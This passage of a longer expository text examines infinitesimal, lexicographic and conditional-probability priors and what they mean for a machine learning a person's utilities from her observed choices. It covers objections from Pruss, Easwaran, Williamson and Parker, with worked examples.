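With equal weights, the probability of 0.8 is 1/3 conditional on {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}, and 1/1,000 conditional on any set of a thousand values that includes it. As λ grows, these probabilities approach zero, so their ordinary limit is zero. The fifth axiom instead uses a limit that treats the whole rule assigning 1/(size of λ) to each λ as a hyperreal, 1/N. According to *Non-Archimedean Probability*, this limit exists for every such rule, even one that does not converge in the ordinary sense, and two rules that differ for all sufficiently inclusive λ have different limits, which is why 1/N is not zero. If the designer uses the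 same ultrafilter as for H, each real θ has the same probability as before.

Countable additivity can't hold in its usual form. If a designer adds up infinitely many probabilities of 1/N, the running totals 1/N, 2/N, 3/N and so on never exceed 1, but they have no least upper bound, so the ordinary infinite sum does not exist. Benci and colleagues replace it with a sum built from finite sets. To find the probability of a union of infinitely many non-overlapping sets, the designer conditions on a finite set λ, which can overlap with only finitely many of them, adds those finitely many probabilities, and takes the new limit. This works for families of any size, so the probabilities of the uncountably many values of θ add up to 1 in this sense. Under the uniform prior, those probabilities are all zero, and no method of adding them gives 1.

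The weights must be real, which restricts the priors a designer can build. Conditional on {0, 0.8}, the probability of 0 must be a real number strictly between 0 and 1, so neither value can be infinitely more probable than the other. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability*, illustrate the restriction with a lottery on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, where 0 has an infinitesimal probability and every other number has an ordinary positive one. No probability function that satisfies all five axioms comes infinitely close to the conditional probabilities of that lottery.

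This matters for the point mass of 0.01 on θ = 0, which let the machine learn that the person didn't care about the colour of her phone. Under the five axioms, a designer can't keep this point mass and give each of the other values an infinitesimal probability, because uncountably many positive weights add up to something infinite, and dividing any single weight by that total gives an infinitesimal. Brickhill and Horsten represent a single proposition by infinitely many points, which suggests a way around this. A designer could split "θ = 0" into infinitely many duplicates that make up 1% of the total. A simpler option is to give up the fifth axiom and mix the point mass and the infinitesimal prior directly, with weights 0.01 and 0.99. The mixture still gives every hypothesis a positive probability and satisfies the first four axioms.

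### Equal weights on the whole numbers

A fair lottery on the whole numbers is a simpler case. It corresponds to the designer who sees no reason to favour any number of books for the person's shelf over another. Since the hypotheses form a sequence, the finite sets {1, 2, …, n} are enough. With equal weights, the probability of a set A is the hyperreal represented by the sequence whose nth term is the proportion of the first n numbers that belong to A. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, denoted α.

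| Number of books she wants | Proportion of the first n numbers, for large n | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 | 1/n | 1/α |
| At most a million | 1,000,000/n | 1,000,000/α |
| A perfect square | About 1/√n | About 1/√α |
| A multiple of 3 | About 1/3 | Infinitely close to 1/3 |
| Anything except 12 | (n − 1)/n | 1 − 1/α |

The set of perfect squares has an infinitesimal probability that is infinitely larger than that of any finite set. The probability of an even number is 1/2 if the set of even positions is large, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if the set of odd positions is large.

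Benci and colleagues give two reasons why α can't be replaced by ω, Georg Cantor's smallest infinite ordinal, with each number getting a probability of 1/ω. Ordinals have no reciprocals, and ω is too small to be the size of the set of all whole numbers. The sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on account for every finite size, so the set of even numbers must have an infinite size, and the set of all whole numbers must have a larger one.

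This prior gives every whole number the same nonzero probability, which no ordinary prior can do, but it is an odd description of how many books somebody wants. The probability that she wants at most a million is infinitesimal, so the machine starts out almost certain that she wants more. Any prior that treats all whole numbers alike has the same effect, including those that give up countable additivity. The infinitesimals help once she narrows the range. If she says that she wants between 40 and 60 books, each of the 21 possibilities gets probability (1/α)/(21/α) = 1/21. If the prior gave each number a probability of zero, the same calculation would be 0/0, which is undefined.

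### Distributions in order of priority

A lexicographic probability system avoids sequences and ultrafilters in simple cases. It is a list of ordinary distributions, μ0, μ1, μ2 and so on, in which a later distribution matters only where the earlier ones don't settle the question. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel introduced the modern version in 1991 for decision theory and games. In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern traces the idea of using several measures back to Alfréd Rényi in the 1950s.

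For the machine that considered only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, let μ0 give 0.2 and 0.5 probability 1/2 each, and let μ1 give 0.8 probability 1. The list corresponds roughly to μ0 + εμ1, and normalising it to sum to 1 gives (1 − ε)μ0 + εμ1. The first two values then have probability (1 − ε)/2 each, and 0.8 has probability ε. A third distribution would get a weight of ε², which is infinitely smaller than ε, and μ0 would get 1 − ε − ε².

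The machine compares options by their expected utility under μ0 and uses μ1 only to break ties. Its estimate of θ is 0.35 under μ0 and 0.8 under μ1, so μ1 affects its choice between B and the lottery only when q is exactly 0.35. In hyperreal terms, the estimate is 0.35 + 0.45ε.

Later distributions can also refine probabilities that were already positive. Halpern gives an example with two possibilities, which here can be θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. Suppose μ0 assigns probability 1/2 to each, and μ1 assigns probability 1 to θ = 0.8. A machine with these beliefs considers θ = 0.8 more probable, but only infinitesimally. It would therefore rather win £1 if θ is 0.8 than £1 if θ is 0.2, but it would switch if the second prize rose by any positive real amount, such as £0.01.

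Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel update on evidence by dropping every distribution that gives the evidence probability zero and conditioning the others on it. Suppose the three-value machine learns for certain that θ is above 0.6. It drops μ0, which gave that event probability zero, and μ1 becomes the first distribution, so the machine now assigns probability 1 to θ = 0.8. If its prior had been an ordinary one equal to μ0, the update would have been undefined.

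Halpern shows that when there are finitely many possibilities, the designer never needs more distributions than possibilities. That means at most three for the three values of θ and thirteen for the thirteen rankings of three outcomes. If θ can be any number from 0 to 1, the list must be much longer. For example, if μ0 is uniform on that interval and μ1 puts all its probability on θ = 0, then 0.8 still has probability zero under both. Halpern describes a list that covers every value. It starts with the uniform distribution, followed by a separate distribution for each real number between 0 and 1 that puts all its probability on that number. The numbers follow a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty set of them has a first member.

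Every θ has positive probability somewhere in this list, so the list satisfies Cromwell's rule, but it is hard to see why a designer would want it as a prior. Each value is infinitely more probable than all later values combined, and nothing about the person justifies placing 0.8 before or after 1/√2. A well-ordering of the reals also depends on the axiom of choice, so a designer who adopts lexicographic probabilities to avoid ultrafilters gains little when the hypotheses form a continuum.

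### Taking conditional probability as basic

Conditioning on an event of probability zero doesn't require infinitesimals at all. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti proposed in the 1930s to start with conditional probabilities and derive the unconditional ones from them. A Popper function C(A, B) gives the probability of A conditional on B as an ordinary real number, even if B has an unconditional probability of zero. For each B that is not treated as impossible, the values C(A, B) must be a finitely additive probability distribution with C(B, B) = 1. A product rule connects the different conditions:

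C(A and B, D) = C(A, D) × C(B, A and D)

For the uniform prior on θ, the designer can set the unconditional probability C(θ = 0.8, anything) to 0 and the conditional probability C(θ = 0.8, θ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8) to 1/3. The product rule allows this because 0 = 0 × 1/3, but it would equally allow 1/2 or 0.9, so the designer has to supply the conditional probability separately. A Popper function therefore allows conditioning on an event of probability zero, but it does not provide regularity, because the unconditional probability of θ = 0.8 is still zero.

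Any regular hyperreal prior determines a Popper function. To find C(A, B), the designer divides the probability that A and B both hold by the probability of B and takes the standard part, which can erase infinitesimal differences. In the example where 0.8 was infinitesimally more probable than 0.2, the Popper function assigns each a probability of one half, and according to Halpern, no conditional probability space produces the machine's preferences between the two prizes.

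For a finite list of utility functions, hyperreal and lexicographic priors are equivalent. Halpern proves that each prior of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that ranks every pair of real-valued gambles in the same way. It doesn't matter which infinitesimal the designer chooses for ε. Popper functions on a finite space correspond exactly to the lexicographic systems in which each later distribution puts all its probability on a set to which the earlier ones gave zero. A designer with three candidates, or thirteen rankings, can therefore use the lexicographic list without hyperreals or Popper functions.

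With infinitely many hypotheses, the formalisms are no longer equivalent. Halpern shows that every lexicographic system still has an equivalent hyperreal prior, but some hyperreal priors, such as the fair lottery on the whole numbers, have no lexicographic equivalent. If a list of distributions reproduced this lottery, the first one to give some finite set of numbers a positive probability would have to give every single number the same positive probability, which no ordinary distribution can do. A Popper function can represent the lottery, since it can give each number in any set of three a probability of 1/3 conditional on that set. Halpern credits that example to Robert Stalnaker. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that Popper functions and lexicographic systems are equivalent on infinite spaces if both are countably additive, which the fair lottery is not.

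Brickhill and Horsten prove a closer connection for priors that satisfy the five axioms of non-Archimedean probability. Each such prior has a Popper function infinitely close to it. Conversely, for each Popper function there is such a prior whose conditional probabilities differ from the function's values by at most an infinitesimal. To construct that prior, the designer may have to represent a single hypothesis by an infinite set of points, as with the duplicates of θ = 0.

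They also give these priors a lexicographic form, at least for equal weights. They write each probability as a sum of terms, each infinitely smaller than the one before, and show that the first term where two sums differ determines which probability is larger. This is compatible with Halpern's counterexample because the terms don't have to come from probability distributions. In the book lottery, the probability that she wants at most k books is k/α, so the coefficient of 1/α can be any whole number. In (1 − ε)μ0 + εμ1, by contrast, the coefficient of ε is the difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1.

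### What the designer gains

Benci and colleagues list three difficulties that arise when possible events have probability zero: some conditional probabilities are undefined, some bets that could win have no value, and an agent can't learn from evidence that it thought had no chance of occurring. The second recalls Shimony's argument and the £100 promise that a machine with a zero prior on θ = 0.8 would give away. If the probability is 1/N instead, the promise has an expected cost of £100/N, and the machine will refuse to give it away. But it would still sell the promise for a penny, even if the promise were for £1 million. This kind of regularity removes the weakly dominated bet without making the machine much more cautious.

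The gain in conditioning is larger, provided that some evidence can exclude hypotheses outright. A noiseless report of an exact tie left the posterior undefined under a Gaussian-process prior, but a regular prior gives the tie a positive probability, which the machine can divide by to compute the posterior.

Statisticians can also handle such a report with an ordinary prior by conditioning on a narrow band around the tie and letting its width shrink to zero. But the answer depends on the shape of the band, even among bands that shrink to the same tie, a problem known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose the prior treats the utilities of two options, u and v, as independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The person reports that they are equal, and the machine has to estimate their common value. If it conditions on u − v being within a tiny distance of 0, the estimate is 1/2. If it conditions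 on u/v being within a tiny distance of 1, the estimate is 2/3, because that band gets wider as v increases.

An infinitesimal prior gives a single answer to this question because the tie has its own probability, so the usual ratio applies. With equal weights and evenly spaced square grids as the finite sets, the estimate is infinitely close to 1/2. Other weights or finite sets could make it 2/3. As Benci and colleagues explain, specifying the limiting process narrows the choice of ultrafilters. The designer therefore still has to decide how the limit works, but only once, when building the prior, instead of each time the person reports a tie.

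## Choosing one infinitesimal prior among many

Many different priors give every hypothesis a positive probability. With three candidate values of θ, the designer could give θ = 0.8 a probability of ε, 2ε or ε². For the fair lottery on whole numbers, each ultrafilter produces its own version. Critics of infinitesimal probabilities argue that this freedom makes any choice arbitrary. They also argue that for any given number system, some sets of hypotheses are too large to have a regular prior, and that a regular prior has to treat similar hypotheses differently. Most of these arguments concern lotteries, coins and darts, so how strongly each one applies to a prior over utility functions has to be checked separately.

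### What the ultrafilter decides

In the fair lottery, the probability that the person wants an even number of books is either 1/2 or infinitesimally less, depending on the ultrafilter. A difference that small could only break a tie. But Kremer (2014) points out in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* that the probabilities of some other sets of numbers are far less determinate.

For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 1/9 of the numbers up to 999,999, about 5/9 of those up to 1,999,999, and 1/9 again of those up to 9,999,999. The proportion never converges, so the probability depends on which sets of positions the ultrafilter contains.

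| Number of books she wants | Proportion of the first n numbers, as n grows | Probability, ignoring infinitesimals |
|---|---|---|
| An even number | Settles at 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A number beginning with 1 | Keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9 | Anything from 1/9 to 5/9 |
| 2 to 5, 24 to 119, 720 to 5,039, and so on between factorials | Keeps moving between values ever closer to 0 and 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

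Suppose the machine can choose between £1 if her number begins with 1 and £1 if it doesn't. It would choose the first under some ultrafilters and the second under others. An ordinary prior with a maximum has a similar problem, since the probability that the number begins with 1 is 1/9 if the maximum is 999,999 books and about 5/9 if it is 1,999,999. But a designer can justify a maximum by measuring the shelf, and has no comparable way to justify an ultrafilter.

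The disagreement disappears once she gives a finite range. If she says she wants between 10 and 29 books, the probability that her number begins with 1 is 1/2 under every ultrafilter, because ten of those twenty numbers begin with 1.

Equal weights leave the prior over θ even less determined. Unless the designer requires probabilities to match lengths, as Bernstein and Wattenberg did, some ultrafilters give the interval from 0.79 to 0.81 a probability of at least 0.999. With that requirement, the ultrafilter has little effect on what the machine learns from her choices between B and lotteries, because under the 90% error model the likelihood changes only at the values of q used in those lotteries. The ultrafilter can still break ties. Before any evidence, the estimate of θ might be exactly 0.5 under one ultrafilter, which would make the machine indifferent between B and a lottery with q =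 0.5, and infinitesimally higher under another, which would make it prefer B.

Benci and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how anyone could have conclusive grounds for preferring one ultrafilter. They reply that ordinary probability theory involves a similar choice, because on an uncountable space someone has to decide which sets have probabilities. They also suggest relying on whatever holds under every prior that fits the designer's description. A number beginning with 1 is more probable than a multiple of 10 under all of these priors, so the machine could safely bet on the former. But a number beginning with 1 is more probable than an odd number under only some of them, so the designer would need another rule for that bet.

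Benci and colleagues use the family to argue that one may reasonably bet on the odd numbers over the even ones, since some priors give the odd numbers a higher probability and the rest give the two sets equal probability. But this advantage comes from starting the count at 1, so it looks more like an accident of the list than a reason to bet. If the designer allows for the possibility that she wants no books, and uses the finite sets {0, 1, …, n}, some priors give the even numbers a higher probability and none gives them a lower one.

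### Whether the size of an infinitesimal matters

The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives a more general version of the arbitrariness objection. According to Bottazzi and Katz's *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), he proves that for every hyperreal prior, uncountably many others lead to the same preferences. He concludes that there is no rational reason to give an event one infinitesimal probability rather than another.

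One such alternative doubles the infinitesimal part of every probability and leaves the standard part unchanged. With three candidates, the probabilities (1 − ε)/2, (1 − ε)/2 and ε become (1 − 2ε)/2, (1 − 2ε)/2 and 2ε, which still add up to 1. When the machine compares two options whose utilities are real numbers, the standard part of the difference between their expected utilities determines which option is better. If that part is zero, the sign of the infinitesimal part determines it. Doubling changes neither the standard part nor the sign of the infinitesimal part, so the machine makes the same choice under both priors.

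A designer doesn't have to justify the size of ε when utilities are finite, because it affects no choice. Its arbitrariness is more of a problem for a philosopher who thinks that ε measures exactly how strongly somebody believes something. The size of ε would also matter if utilities could be infinite. An outcome worth 1/ε adds 1 to an option's expected utility if its probability is ε, and 2 if its probability is 2ε. A designer who combines infinitesimal probabilities with non-Archimedean utilities, such as those that Benavoli and colleagues use, would therefore have to choose the scales of the probabilities and utilities together.

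Bottazzi and Katz reply that Pruss relies on "external" measures. An internal set or function, such as the hyperfinite set H, is built position by position from a family of ordinary sets or functions, and the transfer principle applies only to internal objects. By transfer, N equal probabilities on the members of H must add up to 1, so each must be 1/N. The doubled prior gives each member 2/N, and these add up to 2. It still gives H a probability of 1, but only because it doesn't require H's probability to equal the sum of its N parts. The fifth axiom of Benci and colleagues has a similar effect. The original and doubled priors agree conditional on every finite set, so a given limit rule can produce only one of them.

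This reply determines the probability once the designer has chosen H, but the choice of H is still open. Adding one member to H would change the probability from 1/N to 1/(N + 1). Pruss allows, in a passage that Bottazzi and Katz quote, that a family of hyperreal priors may escape his objection.

Another argument by Pruss, from 2014, shows why it is risky to compare infinitesimals from different constructions. Suppose each ordinary whole number has probability ε in a fair lottery, and let M be an infinite hyperreal whole number much smaller than 1/ε. A fair lottery on the numbers from 1 to M includes all the ordinary whole numbers and infinitely many others. Yet it seems to give each ticket a probability of 1/M, which is greater than ε, so a ticket would have a better chance in the larger lottery. Benci and colleagues answer that 1/M comes from an internal theory, which doesn't assign a probability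 to the set of ordinary whole numbers. If their own theory covers both lotteries, a ticket in the larger one has the smaller probability. A designer who builds separate priors for a shorter and a longer list of utility functions therefore can't assume that ε means the same in both.

### More structure than a state of belief

Kenny Easwaran objected in 2014 that hyperreal probabilities add structure that beliefs don't have. Some comparisons between hypotheses follow from logic alone. For example, "θ is 0.7 or 0.8" includes "θ is 0.8" and more. Logic doesn't determine whether an odd number of books is more probable than an even number, but hyperreal probabilities have to rank the two or make them exactly equal. According to Benci and colleagues, Easwaran prefers real-valued probabilities, supplemented by the logical comparisons for making decisions. A machine with a uniform prior that was offered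 the same prize on either "θ is 0.7 or 0.8" or "θ is 0.8" could then choose the first because it includes the second, even though both have probability zero.

This method doesn't help compare hypotheses that don't overlap. An equal-weight infinitesimal prior gives "θ is 0.2 or 0.5" a probability of 2/N and "θ is 0.8" a probability of 1/N, so a machine with that prior would rather win a prize if the first is true than if the second is. Easwaran's machine would have no reason to prefer either. But a Popper function can make the same comparison with real numbers, by giving the two hypotheses probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 conditional on θ being 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

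Easwaran also argues that no physical agent could have hyperreal degrees of belief. Two of his premises are that beliefs depend on physical states and that real numbers can describe every physical quantity. Benci and colleagues cite critics who reject the second premise, and they add that a theory of probability shouldn't depend on current physics. A simpler answer is that a machine can store 0.35 + 0.45ε as two ordinary numbers with a rule for comparing such pairs, so its physical state has all the structure it needs. This answer doesn't extend to ultrafilters, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many finite descriptions, so a machine's memory could not specify most of them. Easwaran's objection is therefore stronger against an infinitesimal prior on every θ between 0 and 1 than against one on three candidates.

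### Too many hypotheses for the number system

Alan Hájek and Pruss argue that for any number system fixed in advance, some set of hypotheses is too large for a regular prior. Suppose there are more hypotheses than numbers in the system. Arrange the hypotheses in a well-ordering, and for each one take the set of all hypotheses that come before it. Each set includes everything in any earlier set and at least one more hypothesis, so if every set has a probability, regularity requires later sets to have larger probabilities. The sets would then need as many different probabilities as there are hypotheses, which is more than the number system can provide.

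How far this affects a value learner depends on what the person has preferences about. If there are a finite number of outcomes, three or more, there are as many distinguishable utility functions as real numbers. The same is true of continuous utility curves for room temperature, because a curve's values at rational temperatures determine all the others. But if the designer allows every function of temperature, including those that jump everywhere, there are more functions than real numbers. The hyperreals built from sequences of real numbers are only as numerous as the real numbers, so they could not provide a regular prior over all those functions.

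The philosopher Thomas Hofweber replies that one can choose the number system to fit the hypotheses. Benci and colleagues do this by constructing their hyperreals from the finite sets of hypotheses, so a larger set of hypotheses has its own number system. They note that the arguments of Hájek and Pruss assume a fixed system and so don't apply. A designer who later adds enough hypotheses may have to replace the numbers as well as the probabilities, which is inconvenient but doesn't make the approach inconsistent. For value learning, this objection seems the weakest, because a designer has little reason to allow utility curves that jump at every temperature.

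### Williamson's infinite run of heads

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals can't save regularity even for a coin. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin once a second, forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and let y be the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so x = y/2. But the tosses from the second onwards form a sequence exactly like the whole one, only starting a second later, so Williamson concludes that x = y. Together, the equations give x = x/2, so x must be 0. Hyperreal numbers obey the same algebra, so x can't be a positive infinitesimal either.

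Williamson reinforces the claim that x = y with a second coin, just like the original, whose first toss takes place at the same time as the original's second toss. The probability that the new coin lands heads forever should be x, because it doesn't matter when the tossing starts. It should also be y, because the new coin's tosses happen at the same times as the original's tosses from the second onward, and the only difference is the original's earlier toss, which is irrelevant.

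Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the two runs on the original coin do differ, since one is a proper part of the other. Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, finds the difference in the mathematical representation of events as sets of complete sequences. "Every toss lands heads" contains one sequence. "Every toss after the first lands heads" contains two, because the first toss can land either way. A set with one member can't be isomorphic to a set with two, so Howson rejects the step to x = y. He accepts that, with infinitesimals, shifting a series of independent tosses by one place can change probabilities, which it never does in ordinary probability theory. In *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument*, he later recast the argument in terms of such shifts and maintained that it still doesn't work.

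Benci and colleagues instead say that Williamson combines two models, one that starts counting at the first toss and one that starts at the second. An endless run of heads has the same probability in each model, but that doesn't make x and y equal within either of them.

In *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, Parker (2018) defends Williamson against both replies. He points out that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them, and that the comparison requires only one model. Parker supports the step to x = y with two premises. The first is that the laws of physics are the same at every time and place, and the second is that an event's chance depends only on those laws and on local, qualitative circumstances. So two runs that differ only in start time have the same chance. Anyone who insists on regular chances must reject one of the premises, and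 Parker reports that Hofweber rejects the second.

Parker seems right about what Williamson meant. A regular model can make y twice x because one set has two members and the other has one, but that doesn't explain why a coin's chances should depend on which toss someone counts as the first.

The argument also applies to the error model for the person's choices. If she slips 10% of the time, let x be the probability that she slips on every choice forever. The same reasoning gives x = 0.1x, so x must be zero. But a machine never sees an infinite run of choices, and the probability of seven slips in a row is one in ten million wherever the run begins. Parker's premises also don't directly restrict the prior on θ. They concern the chances of physical events, and they constrain beliefs only through the principle that beliefs should match known chances. The designer doesn't know of any chance process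 that produced the person's utility function. The designer might still want a symmetrical prior to avoid favouring some preferences over others without evidence.

### Preferences that form a circle

Parker discusses another argument, which goes back to Bernstein and Wattenberg, about a dart that lands on a random point on a circle. It also applies to utility functions, because the possible preferences over three outcomes form a circle if we exclude total indifference.

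To see this, choose the zero point of the utility scale so that the utilities of A, B and C add up to 0, and choose the unit so that their squares add up to 1.5. Each preference then corresponds to exactly one angle φ, with

u(A) = cos φ, u(B) = cos(φ − 120°), u(C) = cos(φ − 240°)

No point on the circle represents a totally indifferent person, because all three of her utilities are 0 whatever unit we choose.

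| Angle φ | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | A best, B and C tied (θ = 0) |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | A best, C worst, θ = 0.5 |
| 49.1° | 0.65 | 0.33 | −0.98 | A best, C worst, θ = 0.8 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | A and B tied, C worst (θ = 1) |
| 106.4° | −0.28 | 0.97 | −0.69 | B best, C worst, A about a quarter of the way up |

Each ranking without ties is a 60° arc, each ranking with one tie is a point between two arcs, and total indifference is the centre of the circle.

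Now suppose the designer wants a prior that stays the same when the circle turns through any angle. Let p₀ be the preference with θ = 0.8, at 49.1°, and let each of the points p₁, p₂, … lie one radian (about 57.3°) further round than the one before. A full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no point repeats. Let S = {p₀, p₁, p₂, …}. Turning the circle by one radian moves each point to the next, so S becomes {p₁, p₂, p₃, …}, which is S without p₀.

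If the prior is unchanged by the turn, S has the same probability with and without p₀. By additivity, the two probabilities differ by the probability of p₀, so p₀ has probability zero. The same reasoning applies to every other point on the circle, whether the probabilities are real or hyperreal. So no regular prior is unchanged by all rotations. An ordinary prior that is uniform in φ is unchanged by all of them, but it gives each individual preference probability zero. In an earlier paper, *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, Parker shows that regular probabilities conflict with rigid motions even for simple, countable sets.

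Rotational symmetry is plausible for a dart because a dartboard can look the same from every angle, but preferences have no comparable symmetry. A turn of one radian changes somebody who likes A best, with B close behind, into somebody who likes B best and A not much more than C. Even if a designer knows nothing about which of these people the machine will meet, that doesn't make every turn of the circle a symmetry of the problem. The circle also depends on the choice of unit. Given that A is best and C is worst, a prior uniform in φ gives a probability of about 0.18 that θ is below 0.2, while a prior uniform in θ gives 0.2, and neither prior is more neutral than the other.

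Even a designer who wanted rotational symmetry would lose little of it. With equal weights, rotating the circle by one radian changes the probability of S only by the infinitesimal probability of p₀.

A more reasonable requirement is that the prior shouldn't depend on which outcome is labelled A. Three outcomes have only six relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing, and these cause no conflict. Swapping two labels twice restores the original labels, as does cycling through all three labels three times. So no relabelling can turn a set of preferences into a smaller part of itself, because repeating it would keep shrinking the set and never restore it. A designer can build a prior with this symmetry by averaging the six relabelled versions of any regular prior. The average still gives every preference a positive probability. The method works for any finite number of outcomes, although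 ten outcomes have 3,628,800 relabellings.

With infinitely many hypotheses, relabelling can cause the same conflict as rotation. In the book lottery, we can rearrange the whole numbers by replacing 1 with 2, each even number with the next even number, and each odd number above 1 with the previous odd number. This turns the set of even numbers into the even numbers without 2, a smaller set that a regular prior must give a lower probability. Benci and colleagues argue that probabilities can't stay the same under every such rearrangement anyway, because every infinite set of whole numbers would then have the same probability, including sparse sets such as the perfect squares.

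### What the designer has to stipulate

The designer first has to choose the weights, which can change a decision once the evidence narrows the possibilities to a finite list. Suppose the machine learns for certain that θ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. With equal weights, its estimate is 0.5, and it gives her a lottery with q = 0.6. If 0.8 has eight times the weight of each of the others, the estimate is 0.71, and the machine gives her B. Infinitesimals don't make this judgement any easier than it is for an ordinary prior on three values.

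If some hypotheses are infinitely less probable than others, the designer also has to assign each hypothesis to a level, such as ε or ε². Suppose 0.2 and 0.5 share almost all of the probability, 0.7 has probability ε, and 0.9 has probability ε². If the machine learns for certain that θ is above 0.6, its estimate becomes infinitely close to 0.7, and it prefers a lottery with q = 0.8 to B. If the designer had put 0.9 at ε and 0.7 at ε², the estimate would be close to 0.9, and the machine would choose B. Using 2ε instead of ε would change neither decision. The designer therefore needs a reason for the order of the levels but not for the size of ε, as long as utilities are real numbers.

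A prior on a finite list doesn't need an ultrafilter. For a continuum or an infinite list, the designer can't write down most ultrafilters, but can state conditions that the chosen one must meet, such as making the probability of each interval infinitely close to its length and treating the three outcomes alike. The choice among the ultrafilters that meet these conditions can still affect exact ties and bets on sets with no limiting proportion, such as the numbers that begin with 1. If one of the machine's decisions depends on that choice, the designer should add a condition that determines the decision or a separate rule for breaking the tie, since nothing known about the person favours one of the remaining ultrafilters over another.

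## Updating infinitesimal probabilities on observed choices

Lewis and Skyrms both argued for regular priors partly because a probability of zero blocks learning. An infinitesimal prior blocks learning almost as much. If the person sometimes chooses by mistake, a machine that starts with probability ε for θ = 0.8 will never assign that value a probability of even one in a million, however many choices it observes.

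### Seven choices from an infinitesimal start

The three candidates for θ are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but 0.8 now has an infinitesimal prior ε, with the rest divided equally between the other two. The person picks B seven times when the alternative is the lottery with q = 0.6. Each pick multiplies the odds on 0.8 by nine, so the odds are about 9ⁿε after n picks and about 4,782,969ε after seven. Multiplying an infinitesimal by an ordinary whole number gives another infinitesimal, so these odds are still smaller than every positive real number. The machine's estimate of θ has risen from 0.35 + 0.45ε to about 0.35 + 2,152,336ε, and the machine still gives her the lottery. When the prior on 0.8 was one in a million, the same seven picks raised its probability to 0.83.

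The result holds for any hypothesis A with an infinitesimal prior and any data D that had a real chance of occurring:

P(A | D) = P(A and D) / P(D) ≤ P(A) / P(D)

If P(D) is greater than some positive real number r, the posterior is at most P(A)/r, which is infinitesimal. Such an r exists if rival hypotheses with a non-infinitesimal prior give every choice a non-infinitesimal probability. The 90% error model does this, because it gives each choice a probability of at least 0.1 whatever θ is. Any run of n choices therefore has a probability of at least 1/10ⁿ and can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 10ⁿ. The smoother probit model has the same effect, because it never assigns zero probability to a choice between options with ordinary utilities.

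In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) uses this result against Lewis and Skyrms. He calls a proposition minuscule if its probability is zero or infinitesimal, meaning below 1/n for every positive whole number n. Only minuscule evidence can raise the probability of a minuscule proposition even to 0.00001. Someone who rejects zero probabilities because they are so hard to raise should therefore object to infinitesimal ones too.

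Easwaran argues that if people can learn evidence that had probability zero, then a theory that takes conditional probability as basic lets such evidence raise another probability from zero. If they can't, it isn't stubborn to go on disbelieving something that only such evidence could support. This seems right for his main examples, such as a dart hitting an exact line. It is less convincing for one of three candidate values of θ, because seven ordinary choices can favour 0.8 over its rivals by nearly five million to one. A machine that ignores those choices does look stubborn, and the designer who gave 0.8 a prior of ε is at fault.

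Evidence can still change the relative probabilities of two hypotheses when both probabilities are infinitesimal. Suppose 0.7 and 0.8 each have a prior of ε, and the person picks B seven times over a lottery with q = 0.75. The value 0.8 is now 4,782,969 times as probable as 0.7, but this is of no use to the machine until something excludes 0.2 and 0.5, which together still have almost all the probability. If the machine then learns for certain that θ is above 0.6, it will be almost sure that θ is 0.8. If both priors had been zero, the same information would have left it with 0/0.

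### Refuting the likelier hypotheses

If a lexicographic prior has 0.2 and 0.5 on the first level and 0.8 on the second, a single choice can rule out the whole first level when the error model gives slips probability zero. One choice of B at q = 0.6 then has probability zero under both 0.2 and 0.5, so the machine discards the first level and gives 0.8 probability 1.

With the 90% model, seven choices of B don't change the same prior. Both levels give those choices a positive probability, so the machine keeps both levels, and 0.2 and 0.5 remain equally probable on the first.

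The error-free model learns quickly, but a single mistake can mislead it. Suppose her θ is really 0.5 and she slips 10% of the time. The chance of at least one slip in seven choices is about 52%, and the first slip makes the machine certain that θ is 0.8. It will then give her B, which is worth 0.5 to her, instead of a lottery worth 0.6. If she next chooses the lottery herself, the machine can't use the correction, because its only remaining hypothesis gives that choice probability zero and conditioning is undefined.

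A regular prior on every θ between 0 and 1 would avoid the undefined result here, but the machine would become certain that θ is exactly 0.6, because someone who never slips could pick B once and the lottery once only if she were indifferent between them. If she then did the same at q = 0.7, no value of θ would fit. The prior gives every utility function a positive probability, but the error model still gives zero probability to some choices she can make. A designer who wants to follow Cromwell's rule has to apply it to combinations of utility functions and choices.

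One way to do this is to give slips their own infinitesimal probability, such as √ε, which is infinitely larger than ε. Each choice of B then multiplies the odds on 0.8 by about 1/√ε, so two choices cancel the prior of ε.

| Her choices at q = 0.6 | P(θ = 0.8), slips 10% of the time | P(θ = 0.8), slips impossible | P(θ = 0.8), slip probability √ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε | ε | ε |
| B | About 9ε | 1 | About √ε |
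| B, B | About 81ε | 1 | About 1/2 |
| B, B, B | About 729ε | 1 | About 1 − √ε |
| B, then the lottery | ε | Undefined | ε |

The model in the last column avoids both the permanent disbelief of the first model and the undefined result of the second. It does so because the designer decided that θ = 0.8 is about as improbable as two slips, but an ordinary prior can express the same judgement. With a slip rate of 10% and a prior of 1/82, the odds on 0.8 start at 1 to 81, become even after two choices of B and reach nine to one after three.

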